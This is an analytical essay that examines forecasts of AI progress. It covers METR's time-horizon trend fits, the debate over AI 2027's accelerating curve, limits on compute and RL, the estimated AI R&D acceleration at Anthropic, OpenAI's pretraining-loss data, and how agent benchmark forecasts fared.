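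Jonas Moss made a more careful comparison in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and estimated both from the models' passes and failures. Longer tasks are harder on average, but two tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Moss then modeled the rise in ability over time with four kinds of curve and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

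If ability follows a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. With a quadratic, the growth speeds up. With a power law, it can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve has a ceiling. The four curves predicted the omitted results almost equally well, with scores at most about six points apart, but their forecasts for a 50% horizon were very different.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
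|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Its date for a one-month horizon makes sense only if a month means about 730 hours, counted round the clock. Using 167 working hours instead would make the date about nine months earlier.

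If a model must have an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-month task of average difficulty for its length, the straight line's date moves from September 2028 to February 2029. If the task is chosen at random from those of that length, the date becomes October 2030, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. The two definitions give dates 20 months apart, though Moss says the choice between them affects forecasts by no more than about a year. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that Moss's method gave the latest model an 80 per cent horizon of about 110 minutes under one definition and 5 minutes under the other, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

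Kwa also objected that Moss had left out the models from before 2023, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period. When Moss added the older models, the scores came even closer together, within about three points, but the data now had a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fit well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches an infinite horizon on a definite date, and found that the data hardly changed his initial assumption about the date.

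Moss's conclusion holds for the data he had. Because the four curves score similarly, anyone choosing among them must rely on something other than the fit. The scores do not show that the curves are equally good at forecasting, since leaving out individual results mostly tests whether a curve can fill gaps in the past. Moss also treats the human times as exact and warns that this makes his intervals too narrow.

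The four curves are no longer equally credible. Each new record makes it less likely that growth will level off early, but it is still hard to tell steady growth from accelerating growth because the two curves diverge slowly.

### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario relied on a timelines model that gave substantial weight to accelerating growth. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025. It assigned a 45% probability that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would take about 4.1 and the third about 3.6.

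Titotal, a computational physicist, examined this curve in June 2025. The time needed for n doublings is

time = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

where T is the first doubling time and r is 0.9. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks to nothing and the total approaches T / (1 − r), which is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

Growing from 15 minutes to ten years of full-time work, about 20,000 hours, takes 16.3 doublings. That would take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, but only 37 months on the accelerating curve. If AI in early 2025 could manage only one-millisecond tasks instead of 15-minute tasks, the constant rate would add 89 months to the forecast, while the accelerating curve would add only seven. (These calculations leave out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research.) A forecast that moves by only seven months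 when present ability falls by a factor of 900,000 seems to depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

Lifland and his co-authors reply in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that titotal changed one input and wrongly left another alone. They think the time each doubling takes depends on how capable AI is, not on the date. If AI were much less capable, the current doubling time should also be longer, and the whole curve should shift to the right. With that adjustment, the millisecond start adds about 26 years. This is a good answer to the objection about the starting value, but the curve is still just as sensitive to T. With T at 6 months, the top of the team's later range, instead of 4.5, the infinite horizon arrives after 60 months rather than 45.

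Titotal's second complaint was that the curve fitted history badly. When he ran the model backwards, the accelerating version missed METR's earlier points. It also implied that AI research in 2022 had gone more slowly than it would have without AI help. Lifland traced this to a mistake in the code. The program estimated how much AI would speed up research between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder, and at the halfway point it gave a factor of 3.06 where he had intended 1.87. Correcting the mistake delayed the median forecast date by nine months.

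After the correction, the accelerating curve matched the past fairly well, and the constant-rate curve missed the three earliest points by more than before. The authors say the good match was "in significant part due to luck", because they had not checked the fit before publishing. The correction, together with fixes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own, moved this version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. The authors call this normal for a young field, but a 27-month shift is long compared with the original wait of a little over two years.

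A graph that the team circulated made the fit harder to judge. It showed an accelerating curve beside METR's points, and two authors cited new models that landed on the curve as modest support for their forecast. But titotal discovered that the curve did not come from the timelines model, and the team later found a mistake in how the curve made each doubling easier. They apologised, but noted that the real model predicted slower growth in 2025, so the new models would have looked even more favourable beside it.

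Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, when the other had reached only a few months. Lifland and his co-authors agree with this part of the critique but not with Titotal's advice, which is to make plans that would survive being badly wrong about AI. They reply that someone deciding whether to start law school has to assume something about when AI will transform a lawyer's job, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

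### What justifies the acceleration

If the data cannot establish that growth will accelerate, the claim needs other support, and AI 2027 offers two arguments. The first is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a curve can reach infinity at a finite level of computing power only by growing faster than exponentially. The second is that long projects depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years of work should require fewer new skills than doubling it from one minute to two.

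The first argument may be right that growth in the horizon will eventually accelerate, but it doesn't establish when. The horizon could double at a steady rate until just before AI overtook people on the longest tasks. The team concedes that this is conceivable but considers an earlier acceleration more likely. For the second argument, Lifland used his own coding experience to estimate how hard various increases in the horizon would be. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling needs 7 per cent less effort than the one before, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30 per cent less. The team chose 8 per cent as the median for its next model, partly because 30 per cent fitted past progress poorly.

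Titotal considers such reasoning too weak to support a forecast. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. He has a point, since METR's earliest horizons are a few seconds long and come from a different set of tasks. But the AI 2027 forecasters go further and say that neither a good nor a bad match with the past should count for much. That is consistent, and it also means that their curve is mainly a judgement about the future, with the historical data as its starting point.

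The dispute also applies to its replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). This model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, largely because it projects less help from AI before then. It also measures progress in effective compute instead of months. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor", d, is the effort each doubling of the horizon takes relative to the one before. Growth is steady if d is 1 and accelerates if d is lower. The model has 33 parameters, and changing d alone can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, as Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

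Past data can hardly determine d, because small differences in it take many doublings to show. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same effort, so five doublings take five units. If d is 0.92, each doubling takes 8 per cent less effort than the one before, and five take 4.3 units, or 15 per cent less in total. Twenty doublings would take 20 units in the first case and 10.1 in the second. METR's change to suite 1.1 alone raised the number of doublings measured between GPT-4 and GPT-5 by 25 per cent. A routine revision of the tasks can therefore hide or imitate the difference between a steady trend and one that reaches twenty doublings with about half the effort.

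### Who is overfitting

The single sigmoid is the clearest case of overfitting in the strict sense. It fit the newest models to within minutes, but the next models exceeded its ceiling. METR's seven-month exponential underfit the data. With only two parameters, it could not capture a change of pace that was already visible, so its forecasts were too low.

AI 2027 set most of the parameters in its accelerating model by judgement, and did not compare the resulting curve with history until titotal did. Critics are right that the model had far more parameters than METR's 11 data points at the time could determine. But "overfitting" is a misleading name for the problem, which was too little attention to the data. The practical harm is similar, because readers may mistake a detailed simulation for a measurement.

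Both camps have also guessed a ceiling and then treated it as a finding. The AI 2027 team forecast when AI would score 1.5, about the level of the best human, on the research benchmark RE-Bench. They fitted an S-shaped curve whose maximum they set at 2.0. They reported that maximums between 1.75 and 2.25 hardly changed the date, but that whole range is above the target, and with a maximum of 1.4 the curve would never reach it. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the curve implied that AI had almost reached its maximum already. The plateau forecast has the same flaw, because the height of an S-shaped curve is mostly a guess until growth has clearly slowed.

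Since early 2026, results have favored forecasters who predicted exponential growth, especially those who used the faster rates. A year of fast progress supports steady or accelerating growth over an early plateau, but it doesn't show whether growth will stay steady or accelerate over the next ten doublings. Someone who now starts a new trend line in 2025 because progress looks faster still is making the same choice again, with even fewer points.

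In the same note for METR, Kwa also tried dropping the time horizon altogether. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the larger model, and rules out accelerating horizons. It gives a median of 2032 for the automation of 99 per cent of AI research and development. He takes the rough agreement between the two models as a sign that the larger one's conclusions survive simplification. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because he took many of his parameter values from other timelines models and from asking colleagues. He would like to test his model on earlier years but doubts this is feasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the AI Futures team similarly added evidence on developers' productivity and on revenue to a model that had relied on METR's horizons.

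## Whether the causes of the trend will last

A fitted curve summarises the results of some process, such as developers buying more chips each year, and it will hold only while that process continues. If developers run out of money or someone finds a better method, results will depart from the curve.

### Several advances in one line

Several causes produced the AI trends. Much of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 came from larger training runs. From late 2024, developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. They also let models reason for longer before answering, which takes more inference compute.

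Suppose each of three techniques multiplies the time horizon eightfold over two years and then stops helping. If each one starts as the last one ends, the horizon doubles every eight months for six years, which is a straight line on a logarithmic graph. If no fourth technique arrives, growth stops after six years. If the fourth comes a year late, the line is flat for a year and every later milestone is delayed by a year. If it comes a year early, two techniques work at once and the doubling time falls to four months for that year. Anyone who extends the line is assuming that a technique not yet identified will arrive on schedule. Ge and his co-authors built their two-part sigmoid on the same idea.

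Recent figures show one cause of progress taking over from another. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, compared models' capability with their pretraining loss, which is measured after the first stage of training, on raw text, and before reinforcement learning (RL). His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that this loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out whatever RL adds. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his numbers. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Pretraining at OpenAI had barely advanced, and RL with longer reasoning kept capability rising.

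Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in the one built from WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on that setting. If that explains the result, the acceleration appeared only on the kinds of tasks that reinforcement learning concentrated on, and a forecaster cannot assume that it will spread to others.

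### Limits on the inputs

Chip supply is the most obvious limit on the growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If both rates hold, the largest run's share of new chip capacity doubles every year, so if it started at 3 per cent, it would reach 96 per cent five years later. Long before then, chip production would have to speed up or training runs would have to grow more slowly. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would add 0.4 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.7. Adding Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 0.32 a year for algorithmic progress, gaining four orders of magnitude of effective compute would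 take 5.6 years instead of 3.9.

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord made a different argument for a slowdown. He thought that the growth of pretraining compute had stalled and that its replacement, RL, would soon become too expensive. His evidence came from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics contest, a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20 to 80 per cent.

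Ord then converted this into steps between GPT models, each of which had taken about 100 times more pretraining compute. According to two earlier estimates, that improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, one GPT-sized step would take a million times more RL compute. He linked this inefficiency to how little information a model gets from RL, less than a ten-thousandth as much per operation as from predicting text.

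Scaling RL was still a good deal for developers at first because they started with so little of it. Ord estimated that they had increased it about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, which they can do only once. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining in July 2025. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by about nine.

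Ord's point that RL started from little compute is sound, but his figure of a million depends heavily on the exchange rate he used. With the rate from the board game Hex that Aschenbrenner relied on, a GPT-sized step would take about 60,000 times more RL compute. The rates that Tadepalli cites for language models imply between 100 and 10,000 times. Ord also had to read his slopes from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes, and he assumed that RL methods would stay the same. He expected less progress from compute, and therefore longer timelines. Progress instead got faster in 2026, partly because pretraining started to improve again. Ord may have been right about RL but wrong about AI progress overall, because gains from other inputs can make up for a limit on one.

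Training compute may also matter less than the trend lines suggest. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. That limit is 2.5 to 12.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, training compute would have grown to 56 times GPT-4's in three and a half years.

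Better data is one likely source of the difference. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on many combinations of published methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If this also holds for large models, the trend in "algorithms" depends more on whether developers can keep improving their data than on whether researchers keep finding better methods. The experiment used about a millionth of the compute of a leading model, and the tests were fairly easy, so the proportions could be quite different for leading models.

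Developers can also decide to slow down. PYMNTS, in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, reports that in 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and paused RL for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, while it tightened the security and monitoring of its research systems. Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify either date. A six-week delay would hardly show on a graph covering several years. A legal limit on training could flatten the line for much longer, and the past data points provide no evidence of how likely such a limit is.

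### The acceleration at Anthropic

Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a METR team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index and include models that the company had not released. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR's staff.

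METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and some input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple additive reading, AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7 and other causes added the remaining 0.2. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

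Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The remaining evidence includes informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Anthropic's own figures are more useful. Rodriguez reports that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision.

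The published scores can be interpreted in more than one way. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which would normally produce a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he finds the line is only 1.4 times as steep as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

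The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters a lot for a forecast. The new rate on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, up from about 15. Two more years at 1.9 times the old rate would add 57 points, compared with 42 at 1.4 times. The 15-point gap equals a year of progress at the old pace. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That may be so, but readers would have to trust METR on the point in dispute.

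The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale RL a year later, in which case AI assistance isn't needed to explain its faster progress.

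Kaplan's figures partly support this. Between GPT-4o and o3, released about eleven months apart, OpenAI gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, or 24 points a year. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months apart, Anthropic gained 10 points with almost no change in loss, or 15 points a year, the same as its earlier rate. OpenAI was evidently getting more from RL at the time, and its rate was not far below the 29 points a year that Anthropic reached later. But METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal records of progress in RL and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and ended up convinced by it.

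Whether the acceleration lasts depends heavily on its cause. A late benefit from RL runs out, whereas gains from AI assistance could compound. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Bio Anchors report, now works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Rodriguez describes such a sequence, in which two years' worth of progress takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. If the halving continued forever, these periods would total only twelve months. But the sequence extends a single observed doubling of pace, which is much weaker evidence than even the short trend lines in METR's time horizons.

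A test by METR is also evidence against a quick runaway in AI progress. METR tried AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two of six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, made training 1 and 1.5 per cent faster. Human contributors had managed about 1 per cent for every $2,500 of work. However, the agents started from a record that people had already optimized heavily, and newer models might do better.

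AI assistance also needs chips. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to nearly $800,000 a day for each researcher. Spending growth will have to slow long before that, so any further acceleration will depend on getting more research out of each dollar. METR found no clear bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms for the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and its staff are not confident in it.

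### The acceleration in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code held out of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to 47.

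METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the loss of the 13 models against their release dates and fits two straight segments with a break between them. The fit excludes a further, internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Scaling laws suggest the opposite. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the curve gradually flattens. For the curve to become seven times as steep, effective compute must have grown more than seven times as fast, in orders of magnitude a year, unless something else changed.

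The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokeniser that makes longer tokens raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the early progress would look slower than it was and the ratio would be too high. The fall during 2026 would be unaffected if the tokeniser stayed the same.

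In *gw's Shortform*, another forum user, gw (2026), thinks the simplest explanation is a backlog. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time to a model from about March 2026. It then used existing computing power to train larger models within months. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

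If the backlog explains the break, neither the old rate nor the recent one is the right one to extend. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76 roughly three and a half years later, the loss fell by 0.15, or about 0.043 a year. That average covers both the stall and the recovery. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, about 17 months at the long-run average and nearly three years at the old rate.

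Pachocki also makes a forecast that does not depend on the slope. He watched AI produce a sudden rush of mathematical results and thinks a similar rush of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He grants that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. This is a serious difference, because testing a proof doesn't require a training run, but he is right that deep learning researchers have missed simple ideas for years at a time.

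Within four years, the loss in the same record went nearly flat after GPT-4 and then fell steeply, a few months after Ord had described pretraining as stalled. At the pre-2026 rate, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years, twice as long as it did. A forecaster who allows only for delays would therefore be unprepared for a speedup like this one. The curve may also flatten again for a reason that has little to do with ability. The loss cannot fall below a floor set by how unpredictable OpenAI's code is. Nobody knows where that floor is, but as models approach it the loss must fall more slowly, even if each small gain then matters more.

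### Starting from the task instead of the score

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in March 2025, proposed a way to forecast abilities that have no trend yet. He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that models can already do to some degree. For a task they cannot do at all, he would ask what resources it requires and take the human brain as proof that those resources are enough.

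Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the roughly one billion seconds before the age of 30. He treats this total as the compute needed for training. Leading AI models had passed that figure about two years before he wrote, and for most tasks developers also had as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. But they lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit that Erdil takes from the physics of computation.

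AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total by then. Erdil assumed that the amount needed to find the algorithm was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between that total and 10⁴⁵. He expected the total to grow 1,000-fold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude if it started at 10³⁰, a 20 per cent chance of success, or three of 19 if it started at 10²⁶, a 16 per cent chance. He halved the 20 per cent to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then said the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

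This calculation avoids a weakness of benchmark trends, which is that scores stuck at zero give no trend to extend. It still relies on extrapolation, because the 1,000-fold growth comes from extending a trend in compute. If chip supply held the growth to 100-fold, the result would fall from 20 per cent to 13 per cent. The upper limit matters even more. If 10³⁸ operations were enough to find the algorithm, the result would be 38 per cent, and nobody knows which limit is closer to the truth.

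Erdil's method has done better at predicting which abilities come early. He reasoned that evolution had given people very efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning, so AI should catch up sooner in science. An influential study of jobs, by contrast, had treated scientific skill as protection against language models. The mathematical results of 2026 fit Erdil's view. They are not evidence for or against his percentages, which would be hard to test even in 2030 because a 10 per cent chance is compatible with either outcome.

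## Tool use and the step to real work

The last of the six premises is that models with tools can turn their ability into finished work. Aschenbrenner called this step "unhobbling", and in 2024 it was the least tested part of the argument. A chatbot of that time answered a hard mathematics problem much as a person would if made to give the first answer that came to mind. If it could reason at length, run code and check its results, it would do better without learning any more mathematics. Aschenbrenner expected such changes to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues by 2027. Such a colleague would need to know its company as well as a new employee does after the first few weeks, and it would need much longer to think and full use of a computer.

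Critics could fairly object that this gain had no unit. Compute is measured in FLOP, and forecasters can express better algorithms as a saving in FLOP, but they had no agreed way to measure the benefit of a web browser. Aschenbrenner admitted that these gains were hard to put on the same scale as those from compute and algorithms, though he thought they were about as large. He relied on before-and-after comparisons. By one estimate, individual techniques improved results on many benchmarks as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Better training and tools had also raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of METR's agent tasks from 5 to nearly 40 per cent. These comparisons show that gains occurred, but they don't provide a yearly rate to extrapolate. Developers can also give a model a computer only once, so a large past gain is a poor reason to expect another.

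Agents were not yet doing much useful work either. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that in March 2025 they could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. But it also gives some support to Aschenbrenner, because agents often had the skills for single steps and failed at stringing many together. As with the 30-digit answers, small gains per step compound. If one mistake ruins a 50-step task, raising the success rate per step from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance of finishing from 8 to 61 per cent.

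Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. Developers achieved at least part of this through training, including reinforcement learning. Calling that part "unhobbling" is misleading, because the word implies that the models already had the full ability and only needed it released. Training also uses compute, so a forecaster who adds these gains on top of the growth in compute may count some of them twice.

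### A forecast for agents and how it did

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues fitted a trend to agents' scores in February 2025 and predicted the scores for January 2026.

They compared six methods. Two of them use an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly from a model's training compute or release date. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, which rises in a straight line with compute or date, and then convert it into a score. One measure is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other is a weighted combination of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to best capture the differences between models.

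The researchers backtested each method on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then predicted each group after the first by fitting the method to all the earlier groups. These were the typical errors (root mean square) for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
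|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They chose the second-best method, which predicts from release date by way of the Arena rating, because nearly every leading model had a rating, while some lacked benchmark scores and most had no public compute figure. The backtest was fairly easy because some of the periods it predicted lasted only two months and none of its six benchmarks tested agents.

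For the forecast, the researchers ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real bugs in open-source software, and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. Their simple scaffold gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. METR supplied scores for eight models on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 equals the expert baseline. The researchers made one prediction for little elicitation, as with their own scaffold, and another for the best scaffolds on public leaderboards.

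| Benchmark and scaffold | Predicted for January 2026 | Reached by then | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, plain | 54% | about 74% | 20 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | about 81% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench, plain | 55% | no close match | – |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 76.5%, in ten attempts | about 10 points too low |
| RE-Bench, little elicitation | 0.73 | no close match | – |

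Both SWE-bench results are for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent with its own setup, and the benchmark's maintainers got 74.4 per cent with a scaffold that offers only a command line. In August the best score had been about 75 per cent, according to a comment in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Anthropic reported the Cybench figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so the forecast looks lower against it than it would against a single-attempt score.

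The RE-Bench prediction is harder to check because METR had put the RE-Bench tasks into its time-horizon suite, which records passes and failures instead of an average score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) mentions high RE-Bench scores for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, so the predicted score of 0.73 was probably not much too high.

One of the two SWE-bench predictions was too low and the other too high, so no single change to the growth rate would correct both. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their predictions might be too low, because nearly all their data came from models made before developers turned to reasoning. That explains the error for plain scaffolds, which was about twice the typical error in the backtest. The prediction for the best scaffolds may have been too high because they assumed that a perfect score was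 attainable. Thomas Kwa points out in his January 2026 post for METR that broken or unfair tasks can keep every model from reaching a perfect score. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best scaffolds to reach 90 per cent around March 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from October 2025 to September 2027, so a score of 81 per cent in January was well within the forecast's uncertainty.

### How elicitation moves a trend

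With the plain scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2 per cent. Such scaffolds usually use more inference compute and build in knowledge of the benchmark, for example through separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again.

Better software raised an old model's score from 33 to 62.2 per cent, which increased its odds of success 3.3-fold, from 0.49 to 1.65. The forecast for plain scaffolds rises from 54 per cent in January 2026 to 90 per cent in January 2028, a 7.7-fold increase in the odds over two years. At that pace, new models would take about 14 months to match the gain from better software.

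Models with plain scaffolds are forecast to reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench 22 months later than models with the best scaffolds, but only six months later on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that people had put far less work into Cybench scaffolds. This gap therefore depends partly on how much work engineers have put into scaffolds for each benchmark, and not only on the model.

Elicitation can change the slope of a trend as well as its height. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the score rose by 41 points on plain scaffolds but only 19 points on the best ones. Comparing the older model on a plain scaffold with the newer model on the best one would show a rise of 48 points. The better scaffold multiplied the odds by 3.3 for the older model and by about 1.5 for the newer one. Developers had probably trained much of what the scaffold used to add into the model. The comparison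 is rough because the plain scaffolds were not identical.

The scaffold still matters a great deal on other tasks, so a trend based only on models omits part of what produces the scores. ShellBench tests agents on everyday personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 per cent in one scaffold and 38.1 per cent in another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the first scaffold and lost to it in the second. The choice of model generally mattered more than the scaffold, but the scaffold mattered more for stronger models.

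### Work that is messy, shared or hard to check

Agents now finish long software tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed some tasks in METR's tests that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. By November 2026 the length of these tasks had reached about a working week, and Faisal reports that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kannegieter's complaint that Aschenbrenner argued in the "future conditional" no longer applies to software with clear instructions and automatic tests, though it still applies to other kinds of work.

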